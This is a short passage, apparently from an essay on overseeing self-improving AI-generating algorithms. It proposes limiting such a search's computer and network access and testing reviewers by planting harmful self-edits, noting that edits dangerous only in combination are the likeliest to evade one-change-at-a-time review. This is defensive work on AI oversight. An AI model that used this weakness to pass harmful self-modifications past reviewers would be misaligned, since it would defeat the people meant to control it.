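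The case for this approach would be stronger for an AI-generating algorithm than for the tools Green studied. If, as Clune fears, people can recognize the decisive step only afterwards, their last well-informed decision may be whether to start the search and what access to computers and networks to give it. A laboratory could also test its reviewers beforehand by planting harmful self-edits among ordinary ones and counting how many get into the archive. Some of the planted edits should be dangerous only in combination, because a reviewer who checks one change at a time is most likely to miss those.
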